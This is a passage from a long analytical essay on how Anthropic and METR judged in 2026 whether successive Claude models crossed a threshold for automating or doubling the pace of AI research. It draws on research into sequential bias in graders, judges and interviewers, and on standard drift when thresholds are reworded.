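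For Mythos Preview, the survey was better evidence on whether the model could replace the whole research staff than on the other part of the threshold, whether it could double the pace of progress. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher certainly can't replace the whole staff, so a well-founded "no" would settle the first question but not the second. AI could speed up research while people remain involved, as in METR's example, where AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still choose the direction.

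### Who has to prove what

The wording of a question also determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold can truthfully say that a crossing is unlikely, that it is plausible and that it can't be ruled out. This reader's verdict should lead to stronger safeguards if the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, but it changes nothing if someone has to show that the model is above it.

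The right standard depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model without needed safeguards is nine times as harmful as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. The lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey was of little use by that standard, because a person who put the chance at 2% and a person who put it at 40% could both have chosen it.

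The old language of ruling in and ruling out made this choice fairly explicit. In one of the virology tests for Opus 4.6, a score below 50% ruled out the level of ability being tested, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between called for more evaluation. For automated research, Anthropic admitted that it was in a "gray zone" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Because the company took one of the main precautions without declaring a crossing, a mistaken survey result would have done less harm.

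By April, Anthropic's language had changed. It still listed the saturated research tests as rule-out evaluations, but on a biological design task it compared Mythos Preview with "benchmarks of notable capability", which don't by themselves show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's main reason for the research determination was that the model "does not seem close" to replacing the company's researchers, which it described as a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer.

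This wording more accurately reflects that some tests can no longer rule anything out, but it also makes it easier for an uncertain case to end in a finding of no crossing. Anthropic wrote that dramatic acceleration through narrower abilities should be considered "unlikely by default" because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving its models. That may be a sensible starting estimate, but it requires sceptics to produce evidence of acceleration, whereas the old approach required the company to produce evidence against it. The new approach kept one rule-out test, the trend in overall progress, but that trend had bent upwards and so ruled nothing out.

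Staff opinion remained part of the evidence in the August risk report. Mowshowitz writes that a substantial number of engineers were starting to think a model could fully replace junior employees within several months. The 85% mark on CoBench was a useful addition because it gave readers a number to compare future scores with, which the February survey had lacked. On the pace of progress, SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that the threshold had not been met.

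The phrase "consistent with" appeared again in September's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research as low and described METR's test findings as consistent with that assessment. To know how much those findings support the assessment, a reader would have to ask METR what it would have expected to see from a model that had crossed the threshold.

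## What grading and other repeated judgments show about earlier cases

Even when a question is well worded, a judge's answer can depend on the case they have just finished. For example, a grader reading participants' plans one after another in an uplift trial may give a plan 3 out of 10 after an excellent one, when they would have given it 4 by itself. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in people who judge many cases in a row for a living, such as teachers, immigration judges and baseball umpires.

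### Separating the previous case from the present one

The basic tool is a regression, which finds the formula that best fits a long list of past scores:

Scoreₜ = a + b × Qualityₜ + c × Scoreₜ₋₁ + error

Here t is the case's place in the sequence, and Scoreₜ₋₁ is the score the same judge gave the previous case. The coefficient b measures how closely scores follow true quality, and c measures how much the previous score matters once quality is accounted for. If the previous case has no influence, c is zero. A positive c means that a high score raises the next one, which is called assimilation, while a negative c means that a high score lowers the next one. If c is −0.1 on a ten-point scale, a report read after one that scored 9 will get 0.6 points less than the same report read after one that scored 3.

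A negative c has at least two possible causes. One is a contrast effect, in which the judge looks at the current case and finds it weaker by comparison with a strong case just before it. Another is the gambler's fallacy, in which the judge believes that runs of similar cases rarely happen by chance, and so expects a weak case after a strong one before looking at it.

The main difficulty is measuring quality. If strong cases tend to arrive together and the researcher measures quality badly, c will be positive even for a fair judge. Mixing strict and lenient judges also makes c positive, because a lenient judge's high scores follow one another. Comparing each score with the judge's own average solves that second problem, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) point out in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* that it pushes c slightly below zero. In a short series, one score above the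 average means that the others must average below it.

In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable rulings by Israeli parole boards fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session and recovered after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the boards tended to end sessions with prisoners who had no lawyers, who were less likely to win parole anyway.

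### Contrast and assimilation in marking

Early experiments on essay marking mostly found a contrast effect. In 1975, Loye Hales and Edward Tokar showed that an answer received a higher grade after poor answers than after good ones. In 1984, David Hughes and Brian Keeling gave markers model essays to refer to, but the earlier essays still influenced the marks.

Yigal Attali found the opposite in 2011 among professional raters for a large standardised test. Their scores drifted towards the score they had just given, and the pull was weaker when more time had passed between the two ratings. In the earlier experiments, researchers deliberately put very good or very bad essays before an ordinary one. Professional raters seldom encounter that sequence, which may explain part of the disagreement.

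Similarity between the cases may explain more of the earlier case's effect. In a 2006 experiment by Lysann Damisch, Thomas Mussweiler and Henning Plessner, judges scored a gymnast's routine after watching another gymnast. Their scores moved towards the first performance when they believed both gymnasts came from the same country, and away from it when they believed the gymnasts came from different countries. If capability graders behave similarly, the label on a transcript could determine the direction of the error. Two transcripts labelled "the same model" might get scores too close together, while two labelled "the old model" and "the new model" might get scores too far apart.

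### Thirty million grading records

The largest study of grading order, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (2023), concerns a case's position in the queue rather than the score just before it. Pei, Wang and Li used records from Canvas, software that teachers use to collect and grade work online. The records came from one large American university between 2014 and 2022, and about 10 million remained in the main sample after cleaning.

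Pei and colleagues found that assignments in positions 50 to 60 of a grader's queue scored 0.2 standard deviations below those in the first ten. If the grades in a class have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a difference of 2 points. Graders' comments on assignments later in the queue were also more negative and less polite, even after accounting for the score.

Canvas sorts submissions by surname, so a decline in scores along the queue could reflect differences between students early and late in the alphabet. Pei and colleagues therefore looked at graders who had skipped around so much that their order had little to do with the alphabet, and found that the submissions they graded later still received lower scores. This check is not perfect, since a grader who skips around may leave the weakest work until last.

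Graders who worked from Z to A provide better evidence, because the alphabet still determined their order. When they graded, the disadvantage switched to students with names early in the alphabet. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) reports that these graders made up about 5% of the total.

Having a surname late in the alphabet lowers a student's grade by much less than grades fall from the start of the grading queue to the end. According to the university's account, alphabetical grading raises the grades of students early in the alphabet by 0.3 points out of 100 and lowers those of students late in the alphabet by 0.3. The text of the 2023 draft gives a loss of 0.15 standard deviations for names from U to Z, but the scale on its own graph ends at 0.02. The smaller figure is more believable, because 0.3 points would equal 0.15 standard deviations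 only if grades had a standard deviation of 2 points. Even in the U to Z group, only about 3% of the work was graded in positions 51 to 60.

Smaller studies had found no significant relationship between order and score, perhaps because they were too small to detect one or because the effect depends on the kind of class. Students complained more often about grades given late in the queue, even when Pei and colleagues compared work with the same score, which suggests that accuracy fell along with scores. Falling scores alone would not show this, because a grader could be getting better at spotting mistakes. The researchers suspect fatigue, but they cannot observe it directly in their records.

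### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's decisions were influenced by the one they had made just before, in three occupations. They studied about 150,000 asylum decisions by American immigration judges, an experiment with bank loan officers in India, and about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires. When a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire calls it a strike if it was inside the strike zone and a ball if it was outside. In all three settings, a "yes" made a "yes" on the next case less likely.

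| Decision | Change after a "yes", in percentage points | Larger effect in a narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Grant asylum | −0.5 | −3.3 for similar types of case on the same day, without judges who nearly always decide one way |
| Approve a loan (flat pay) | −8 | −23 for officers with moderate approval rates |
| Call a strike | −0.9 | −1.5 when the umpire called two pitches in a row |

These figures are larger than the share of decisions that changed. If c is the effect and a is the usual rate of "yes" decisions, the share reversed is 2 × |c| × a × (1 − a), which is at most half of |c|. Without the 3.3-point effect, judges would have decided about 1.6% of those asylum cases differently. The 23-point effect corresponds to about 9% of the loan decisions.

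Chen and colleagues accounted for case quality differently in each of the three settings. Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally takes them in the order they were filed. A surge of strong applications would therefore reach every judge in the court, and Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the other judges' recent decisions. They could not tell whether any single asylum decision was right.

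The researchers could check the loan decisions for mistakes because the applications were old and they knew which loans had performed well. The officers reviewed the applications in random order, six to a session. Adjusting for loan performance hardly changed the result, so the officers were making mistakes. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, and an officer who worked this out would be right to expect a bad loan after a good one. But nobody had told the officers about this pattern, and the effect was weakest among those whose pay depended most on accuracy, even though they had the best reason to exploit it.

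The umpires provide the cleanest test, because cameras recorded where each pitch crossed the plate to within a square centimetre. After a called strike, pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another strike, but umpires erred towards calling a ball. This effect was ten to fifteen times larger on pitches near the edge of the zone than on obvious ones.

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy over other explanations. Judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, while a grant and then a denial made no significant difference. A private quota would not explain this pattern, because under a quota only the number of recent grants should matter, not their order. For umpires, the effect was at least as strong after calls that were obvious and correct, which suggests they were not making up for a doubtful call against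 one team.

Contrast is harder to rule out. If it were the cause, an outstanding case should affect the next decision more than one that barely passed. In the asylum and loan data, the previous case's quality made no difference once the researchers controlled for whether it had been approved. But they measured quality imperfectly and accept that contrast could still be responsible.

The effect was smaller among more experienced judges and loan officers, and when loan officers spent longer on a file. These judges and loan officers may still have expected the next case to be different, but examining the evidence carefully reduces the influence of that expectation on the decision.

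### Interviewers who balance each day

People may also try to keep a whole day's scores balanced. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) analysed 9,323 interviews with applicants to an American business school. The 31 interviewers typically saw four or five applicants a day and rated each from 1 to 5. The regression used the average score an interviewer had already given that day instead of the previous score. For each additional point in that average, the next applicant's predicted score was about 0.1 points lower.

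When the day's earlier scores were one standard deviation higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. To make up for this, the applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. The main estimates exclude the first two interviews of each day. Including them reduced the coefficient to between −0.06 and −0.09.

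Simonsohn and Gino checked whether the effect arose because strong applicants tended to be scheduled before weak ones. Earlier scores did not predict the next applicant's GMAT result or work experience, which they should have if scheduling were the cause. When the researchers randomly shuffled each interviewer's real interviews across days, the effect almost disappeared. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews to analyse separately, 17 tended to score an applicant lower after giving higher scores earlier that day, so the effect was not limited to a few interviewers.

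Interviewers' ratings of specific qualities, such as communication and teamwork, showed no significant effect. Contrast should have been easy to see in these ratings, for example when an inarticulate applicant followed an eloquent one, so Simonsohn and Gino think interviewers were balancing their overall scores instead. The effect on overall scores grew as the day went on, which fits this explanation, though contrast could produce the same growth.

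Simonsohn got the data through Gino, who has since been accused of manipulating data in other studies, which she denies. On the website Many Co-Authors (2023), Simonsohn wrote that he had partly checked the files and found no sign of tampering. The school no longer had the old records, and the former employee who had supplied them had not replied. The result is plausible given the asylum and loan findings, but it deserves less weight than those findings until someone confirms where the data came from or repeats the study.

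### Why early cases get moderate scores

The first case in a series can be scored unfairly even though the judge has no previous score to react to. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, attribute this to calibration, which is working out how performances should translate into the available grades. For example, a professor may give the first student a B because an A would leave no higher grade for a much better student later. Until judges know the range of performances, they therefore avoid both ends of the scale, which hurts good performers and helps bad ones.

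Unkelbach and his colleagues tested this with videos of real oral exams, shown either first or fifth in a series of six. The judges were 85 students and 16 professors. Good performances never received an A when shown first but received one 11.5% of the time when shown fifth. Poor performances received an F 22.4% of the time when shown first and 30.6% when shown fifth.

Football referees were also more cautious when they judged fouls as a series. They watched ten fouls that experts had chosen because each had roughly an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls in match order gave yellow cards for 36.4% of them, while referees who judged them as separate scenes in random order gave cards for 47.3%.

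Judges in both experiments may have been comparing the first case with others they remembered, rather than thinking about cases still to come. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach addressed this in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012). Every judge scored the same gymnastics performance, but some expected to score more afterwards. Twelve of the 21 judges who expected only one performance chose "good" or "bad" over "average", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected a series. Neither group had seen an earlier performance in the experiment, so only the expectation could explain a real difference. But the groups were so small that a few different answers would have removed most of the gap.

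The wish to be consistent may also explain some effects that researchers have attributed to fatigue. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues note that a case's position in a sequence affects decisions even when fatigue is unlikely, and suggest that people want to be consistent or at least to appear so.

Juries in the Eurovision Song Contest show a simpler pattern, giving later acts higher marks. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found this whether juries scored each song immediately or scored all the songs at the end, and found the same rise in figure skating. According to BioEd Online's *Compete last finish first*, she thinks judges look for what is new in each performance compared with the previous ones. In a strong field the new features are mostly good, so later performers benefit. Calibration predicts the same rise for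 good performers, so it is hard to tell from these contests which explanation is right.

Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that giving scores only at the end removes the calibration effect. The Eurovision result gives less support for this approach, perhaps because jurors had privately scored each song as they heard it.

Coming last is not always an advantage. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted in a blind test. The students at the end of the Canvas queue lost marks. Such Science reports research from 2024 in which people described others more negatively the later they met them in a sequence. A reviewer who knows only that a report was the last of twenty therefore cannot tell whether its score is too high or too low.

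### What carries over to capability reviews

A panel that scores many transcripts or red-team reports in one sitting does much the same job as these graders. The cases are similar, close together and often ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues found the largest effects under those conditions. Reviewers have more time than an umpire but get less feedback, since a crowd reacts to an umpire's bad call within seconds.

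How much the errors matter depends on how the panel uses the scores. Suppose a panel judges 200 transcripts, finds that the model succeeded in 30% of them, and has a coefficient of −0.05. By the formula above, the previous verdict reverses about 2% of the judgments, or four transcripts. Some become successes and others failures, so the overall success rate hardly changes.

A steady decline in scores along the queue does not cancel out in this way. If graders in an uplift trial read all the reports from people without the model before any from people with it, a drop like the one in the Canvas records could hide a real benefit of 0.2 standard deviations.

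Calibration is most worrying when a single result could decide whether the threshold was crossed. Moderate early scores may barely change the average, because good reports are scored too low and bad ones too high. But a biology threshold may depend on whether anyone produced a workable plan. If the best plan is graded first, it may get a 7 when it would have received a 9 later in the day, and the panel may then report that nobody reached the top of the scale.

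Panels may also rate several risk domains in one meeting, such as biology, cyberattacks and automated research. After finding that a model has crossed two thresholds, members may hesitate to declare a third crossing because three in a row seems excessive. Yet a model that is strong in two domains is more likely to be strong in another, so the verdicts should often agree. The coefficient should therefore not be expected to be zero unless the regression fully accounts for the model's ability in each domain. The asylum data suggest that people who nearly always give the same answer have only a weak urge to alternate.

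None of these coefficients should be applied to determinations about successive models, which developers usually make months apart. Chen and colleagues included only asylum decisions made on the same day as the previous decision or on the next working day, and the effect was about twice as large within a day as across days. Simonsohn and Gino's interviewers were balancing scores within a single day. Over months, a gradual change in the standard is a more likely problem than a reaction to the last determination.

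Calibration might still operate over longer periods. Unkelbach and Memmert leave open what people treat as a series, and suggest that a referee could see an entire career as one. Reviewers applying a new threshold for the first time know that stronger models are coming, so they may be reluctant to use the most serious verdict on the first model that seems to warrant it.

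## Successive models and gradual change

Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a threshold crossing. Suppose a threshold requires progress at twice the baseline pace, and each new model raises the pace by 15%. After five models, the pace is 1.15⁵, or about 2.01, times the baseline. A reviewer who asks only whether each model is a big change from the last will see five small increases and miss the doubling, which a comparison with the baseline would show at the fifth model.

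### Experiments on slow change

In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested whether people overlook a change that happens slowly. Their participants played auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. The auditors earned a share of each estimate they approved, so they had a reason to accept high ones, but they risked a $5 fine if a check showed they had approved an unreasonable one. Over 16 rounds, the estimates climbed to the same suspiciously high level, in small steps for some participants and fairly abruptly for others. About twice as many people approved the high estimates when the estimates had risen in small steps.

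Both groups stood to gain equally from approving, so the money can't explain the difference between them. Gino and Bazerman concluded that the difference arose partly because people fail to notice slow change. Given the accusations about Gino's other studies, other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The experiment also concerns cheating, whereas capability reviewers expect every model to be better than the last and may watch for improvement. Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite for people's own conduct in 2017. Participants in their bribery games were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came all at once than when they reached it gradually.

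Gradual change can also shift the standard people judge by. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning participants did not prevent the shift, and neither did instructing and paying them to resist it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. Levari and colleagues got similar results with harder judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones.

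As AI models improve, gross errors become rarer and impressive work becomes more common. If staff react as Levari's participants did, they will start to count smaller lapses as serious failures and will expect more of a result before it impresses them. Both changes would make a model seem further from replacing a researcher than it is. An officer who judges a handful of models a year may not shift in this way, because the participants judged hundreds of examples in one sitting. Staff who read a model's output all day are more like the participants. In 2021, Wenxuan Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that people did not widen their categories in this way when they learned after each answer whether they were right, but nobody can give capability reviewers that kind of feedback.

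The way a chart presents a change affects how large it looks. In 2025, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues reported experiments with 799 people. Some saw a town's temperatures over many years, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two records reflected equivalent warming, but people who saw the yes-or-no lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that the lake record created an illusion of a sudden shift.

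Threshold determinations are also yes-or-no data, but they give less warning of gradual change than the lake-freezing record does. A lake in a warming town freezes in most winters, then in some, then rarely, so the record shows the trend. Successive models get a "no" every time until one crosses the threshold. Readers see no change and then a jump, though capability may have risen gradually. A continuous index shows models approaching the threshold, but its small increments are easy to dismiss.

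### The bend in the Mythos Preview trend

Anthropic introduced an index of this kind in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, and combined scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method called item response theory estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

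Anthropic found that the trend had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the breakpoint, the date at which it divided the timeline. Suppose, for example, that an index rises by 1 point a month for 20 months and then by 3 points a month for 4 months. An analyst who divides the series at month 20 finds that the pace has tripled. Another who divides it at month 12 averages the fast months with eight slow ones and gets a ratio of 1.67, which is less than a doubling.

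A single exceptional model also strongly influences an estimate based on a short recent window. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, considers whether Anthropic used more training compute than its earlier trend would predict. Leaked information had placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models larger than Opus. If extra compute explained the jump, progress might slow again with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for the internal benchmarks that feed its index, which would inflate their scores.

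Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but attributed the gains to human research. It wanted the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. More staff, better tools or more computing power could speed up progress without that loop, so Anthropic counted only the acceleration that AI caused.

That reasoning fits the purpose of the threshold, but it replaces a question outsiders can partly check, whether the slope has doubled, with one only the company can investigate. Anthropic also reported falling confidence three times, for Opus 4.6, for Mythos Preview and again in August, but never gave a number. A company that starts 95% sure and loses one percentage point each time is still 92% sure after three statements. If it loses ten each time, it is down to 65%. Readers told only that confidence has fallen since the last model can't tell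 which of these describes Anthropic.

### The August finding

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the confidential version, and thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the acceleration as about 2.

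The public wording was true, but a yes-or-no statement can mislead when the number is close to the threshold. "Less than 2" covers both 1.2 and 1.97. A reader who sees 1.97 will expect the next model to cross the threshold and will probably wonder whether the present one already has, as METR did when it called a crossing by 15 July plausible.

Anthropic's explanation of the trend had also changed since April. Zinner writes that it was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but now believed that its models had been "a key factor" in the faster pace continuing up to July. These explanations are compatible, since human discoveries could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it. But a reader who remembered only the April explanation would discount the August figure too heavily when judging whether the threshold had been crossed.

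The strongest model in the August report, an internal one called Model 2, shows how a comparison with the last model can make a change look smaller. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That was the largest jump Anthropic had ever reported, and almost any successor looks modest beside it. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress, and suspects that this understates the improvement. On CoBench, the test built from problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. It is more useful to compare these scores with the 85% mark for a full substitute. Mythos Preview was about 30 points short of that mark, and Model 2 was about 22 points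 short.

### METR's estimate for October

METR's broader assessment concerned a later date. According to Brinsa, METR could talk to Anthropic's researchers between 12 August and 29 October, and saw internal training metrics and the benchmark results of models that the company had not released. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Most of its team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

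In METR's main analysis of the index, scores rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence therefore can't show whether the pace more than doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

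The unreleased models changed how the trend looked. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes that view hard to maintain and counts against the idea that the spring jump was temporary. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. A fortnight later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and these also suggested that progress had accelerated.

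Mowshowitz also notes that the published estimates rose within about six weeks, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and then to 1.9 in METR's estimate. Each increase of 0.2 looks small relative to the uncertainty, but together they moved the estimate from 0.5 below 2 to 0.1 below it. The estimates used different sets of models, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's pace increased in that time.

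### "Not met" and "met" on consecutive days

On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus, which a company files with the American regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic declared the threshold met and gave as its grounds "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall pace of progress. The subject of the judgment had changed often in the earlier documents in the series.

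| Document | Subject of the judgment | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, 7 April | That model's effect on progress | Not crossed, with reduced confidence |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Models up to 15 July | Acceleration below 2 |
| METR's review, 5 November | The same models | Plausibly crossed, though most researchers leaned against |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Anthropic's pace in October | Probably about 2 |
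| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | That model | Not met, uncertain |
| Prospectus amendment, 10 November | Expected models and overall pace | Met |

Zinner points out that the last two answers can both be true, because the system card's answer covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus covers the progress that Anthropic expects in its research. The choice between them matters a great deal because the threshold can be reached by different routes. Judging a single model works for the first route, in which AI replaces Anthropic's research staff, because a given model either can or can't do that. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. The acceleration route concerns the rate of progress across several models, which can't be judged from one model alone.

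In April, Anthropic had tried to join the two by asking about "the model's contribution to the pace of AI development". This contribution could be measured against having no AI or against the previous model. In the example of five models that each add 15%, the fifth doubles the pace by the first measure but adds only 15% by the second. By the second measure, no model in the series would cross the threshold, however fast progress became.

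The baseline also affects the result. One of the policy's two baselines is the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI. METR instead compared October's pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained pace before AI's help was 20% above that average, an estimate of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. Accounts for the public described the comparison differently. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as working about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the year to October 2026 with the previous year.

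A baseline of "a year ago" is the least suitable for a threshold because it moves. If the pace of progress rises by 30% a year, every annual comparison gives a ratio of 1.3, even though progress after three years is 2.2 times as fast as at the start. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by using a period before AI contributed much as the baseline, though people have to agree on when that period ended.

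Timing accounts for the rest of the difference. The August report covered models only up to 15 July, METR's assessment described October, and the prospectus was forward-looking. Anthropic explained in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the better model. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It declared the threshold met on 10 November.

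Relying on expectations is sensible when evidence arrives late, and the policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows it. That wording was already in force when Anthropic published its August report, so a forecast of doubling would have met the threshold then too. Outsiders would find it difficult to establish what Anthropic expected in August. METR lists forecasts for future models among material it could not share, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A forecast is also easier to influence than a measurement, since two people can agree on every past score and still disagree about the next model.

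### How outsiders read the same evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded on 6 November that the threshold had already been crossed. Part of Cotra's case is an estimate of how much researchers' labour must speed up to double the pace of overall progress. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as better methods, so this doubling requires better methods to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the effective speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

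Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR excluded faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. In the model he uses, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else.

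Tadepalli also doubts the figure of 12, partly because of how people reported it. He suggests that someone might say AI makes them 12 times as productive but would hesitate to say 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.3.

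METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace by October, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Even if Tadepalli is right that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI, the threshold may still have been met. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and most people would consider half substantial. His argument is stronger against the claim that AI alone doubled the pace, which is a stricter test than Anthropic's policy sets.

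### Rewording and standard drift

Over the same period, Anthropic also changed the text of its thresholds. Anthropic logs each revision with a short explanation.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | One AI-research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration | Clarifies which thresholds require stronger safeguards |
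| 3.0, February 2026 | Acceleration means compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the text unclear |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Tracks the threat more closely |

The version in force since July replaced the fixed period of 2018–2024 with the baselines described above, and the August risk report has a section on a further "updated threshold" for automated research. Standard drift, in the strict sense, happens while the wording stays the same, so these changes don't qualify. Readers can at least see from a published revision that something has changed. But revisions can have the same effect as drift if a developer rewrites a threshold whenever a model is about to cross it.

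Anthropic's revision of 2 April clarified the threshold more than five weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview and five days before the determination was published. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic rejected, the fourfold gain that staff reported might already have put the model across it. The model fell short on the reading Anthropic adopted, so the clarification may have determined the outcome.

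The clarification was probably still legitimate. Compressing two years of "AI progress" into one describes progress more naturally than productivity, and the danger Anthropic had in mind was a feedback loop in capabilities. Readers had also raised the ambiguity. But when a company clarifies a threshold after seeing the relevant model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outsiders cannot rule out that the result influenced the wording.

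Anthropic openly applied its biological weapons threshold as it was intended rather than as it was written. The threshold covered models able to "significantly help" certain groups create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In the Mythos Preview card, the company conceded that, on a very literal reading, that model and many others already did this by making such groups more productive in general. It instead judged the model against a higher standard, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match, which it did seven weeks later. Mowshowitz considers the new focus on replacing scarce human expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes other routes to a weapon.

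Rewriting a threshold can also bring more models under it. Two weeks after Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level research threshold, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a similar one for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic believed the new threshold would include several of its past models, and it then treated Mythos Preview as covered too. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply wanted to avoid a positive finding.

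Mowshowitz no longer takes such policies literally "in either direction". He expects a developer to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing one in response to a pending event. An article on Webull reports that in August Anthropic began acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly assisting people who seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's response fits his second prediction better than his first.

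Drift in a standard is harder to find when the wording stays the same, because no log records it. It is most likely in the judgment that a model "does not seem close" to replacing research staff, which Anthropic made about Mythos Preview in April and again about Mythos 5.2 in November. Staff may have applied the same standard both times, or they may have come to expect more of a replacement as the models improved. To find out, Anthropic could ask them to judge the April model's work again, unlabeled and mixed with the November model's. If they now rated the old work lower than they had in April, their standard would have risen.

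## Panels, votes and chains of sign-off

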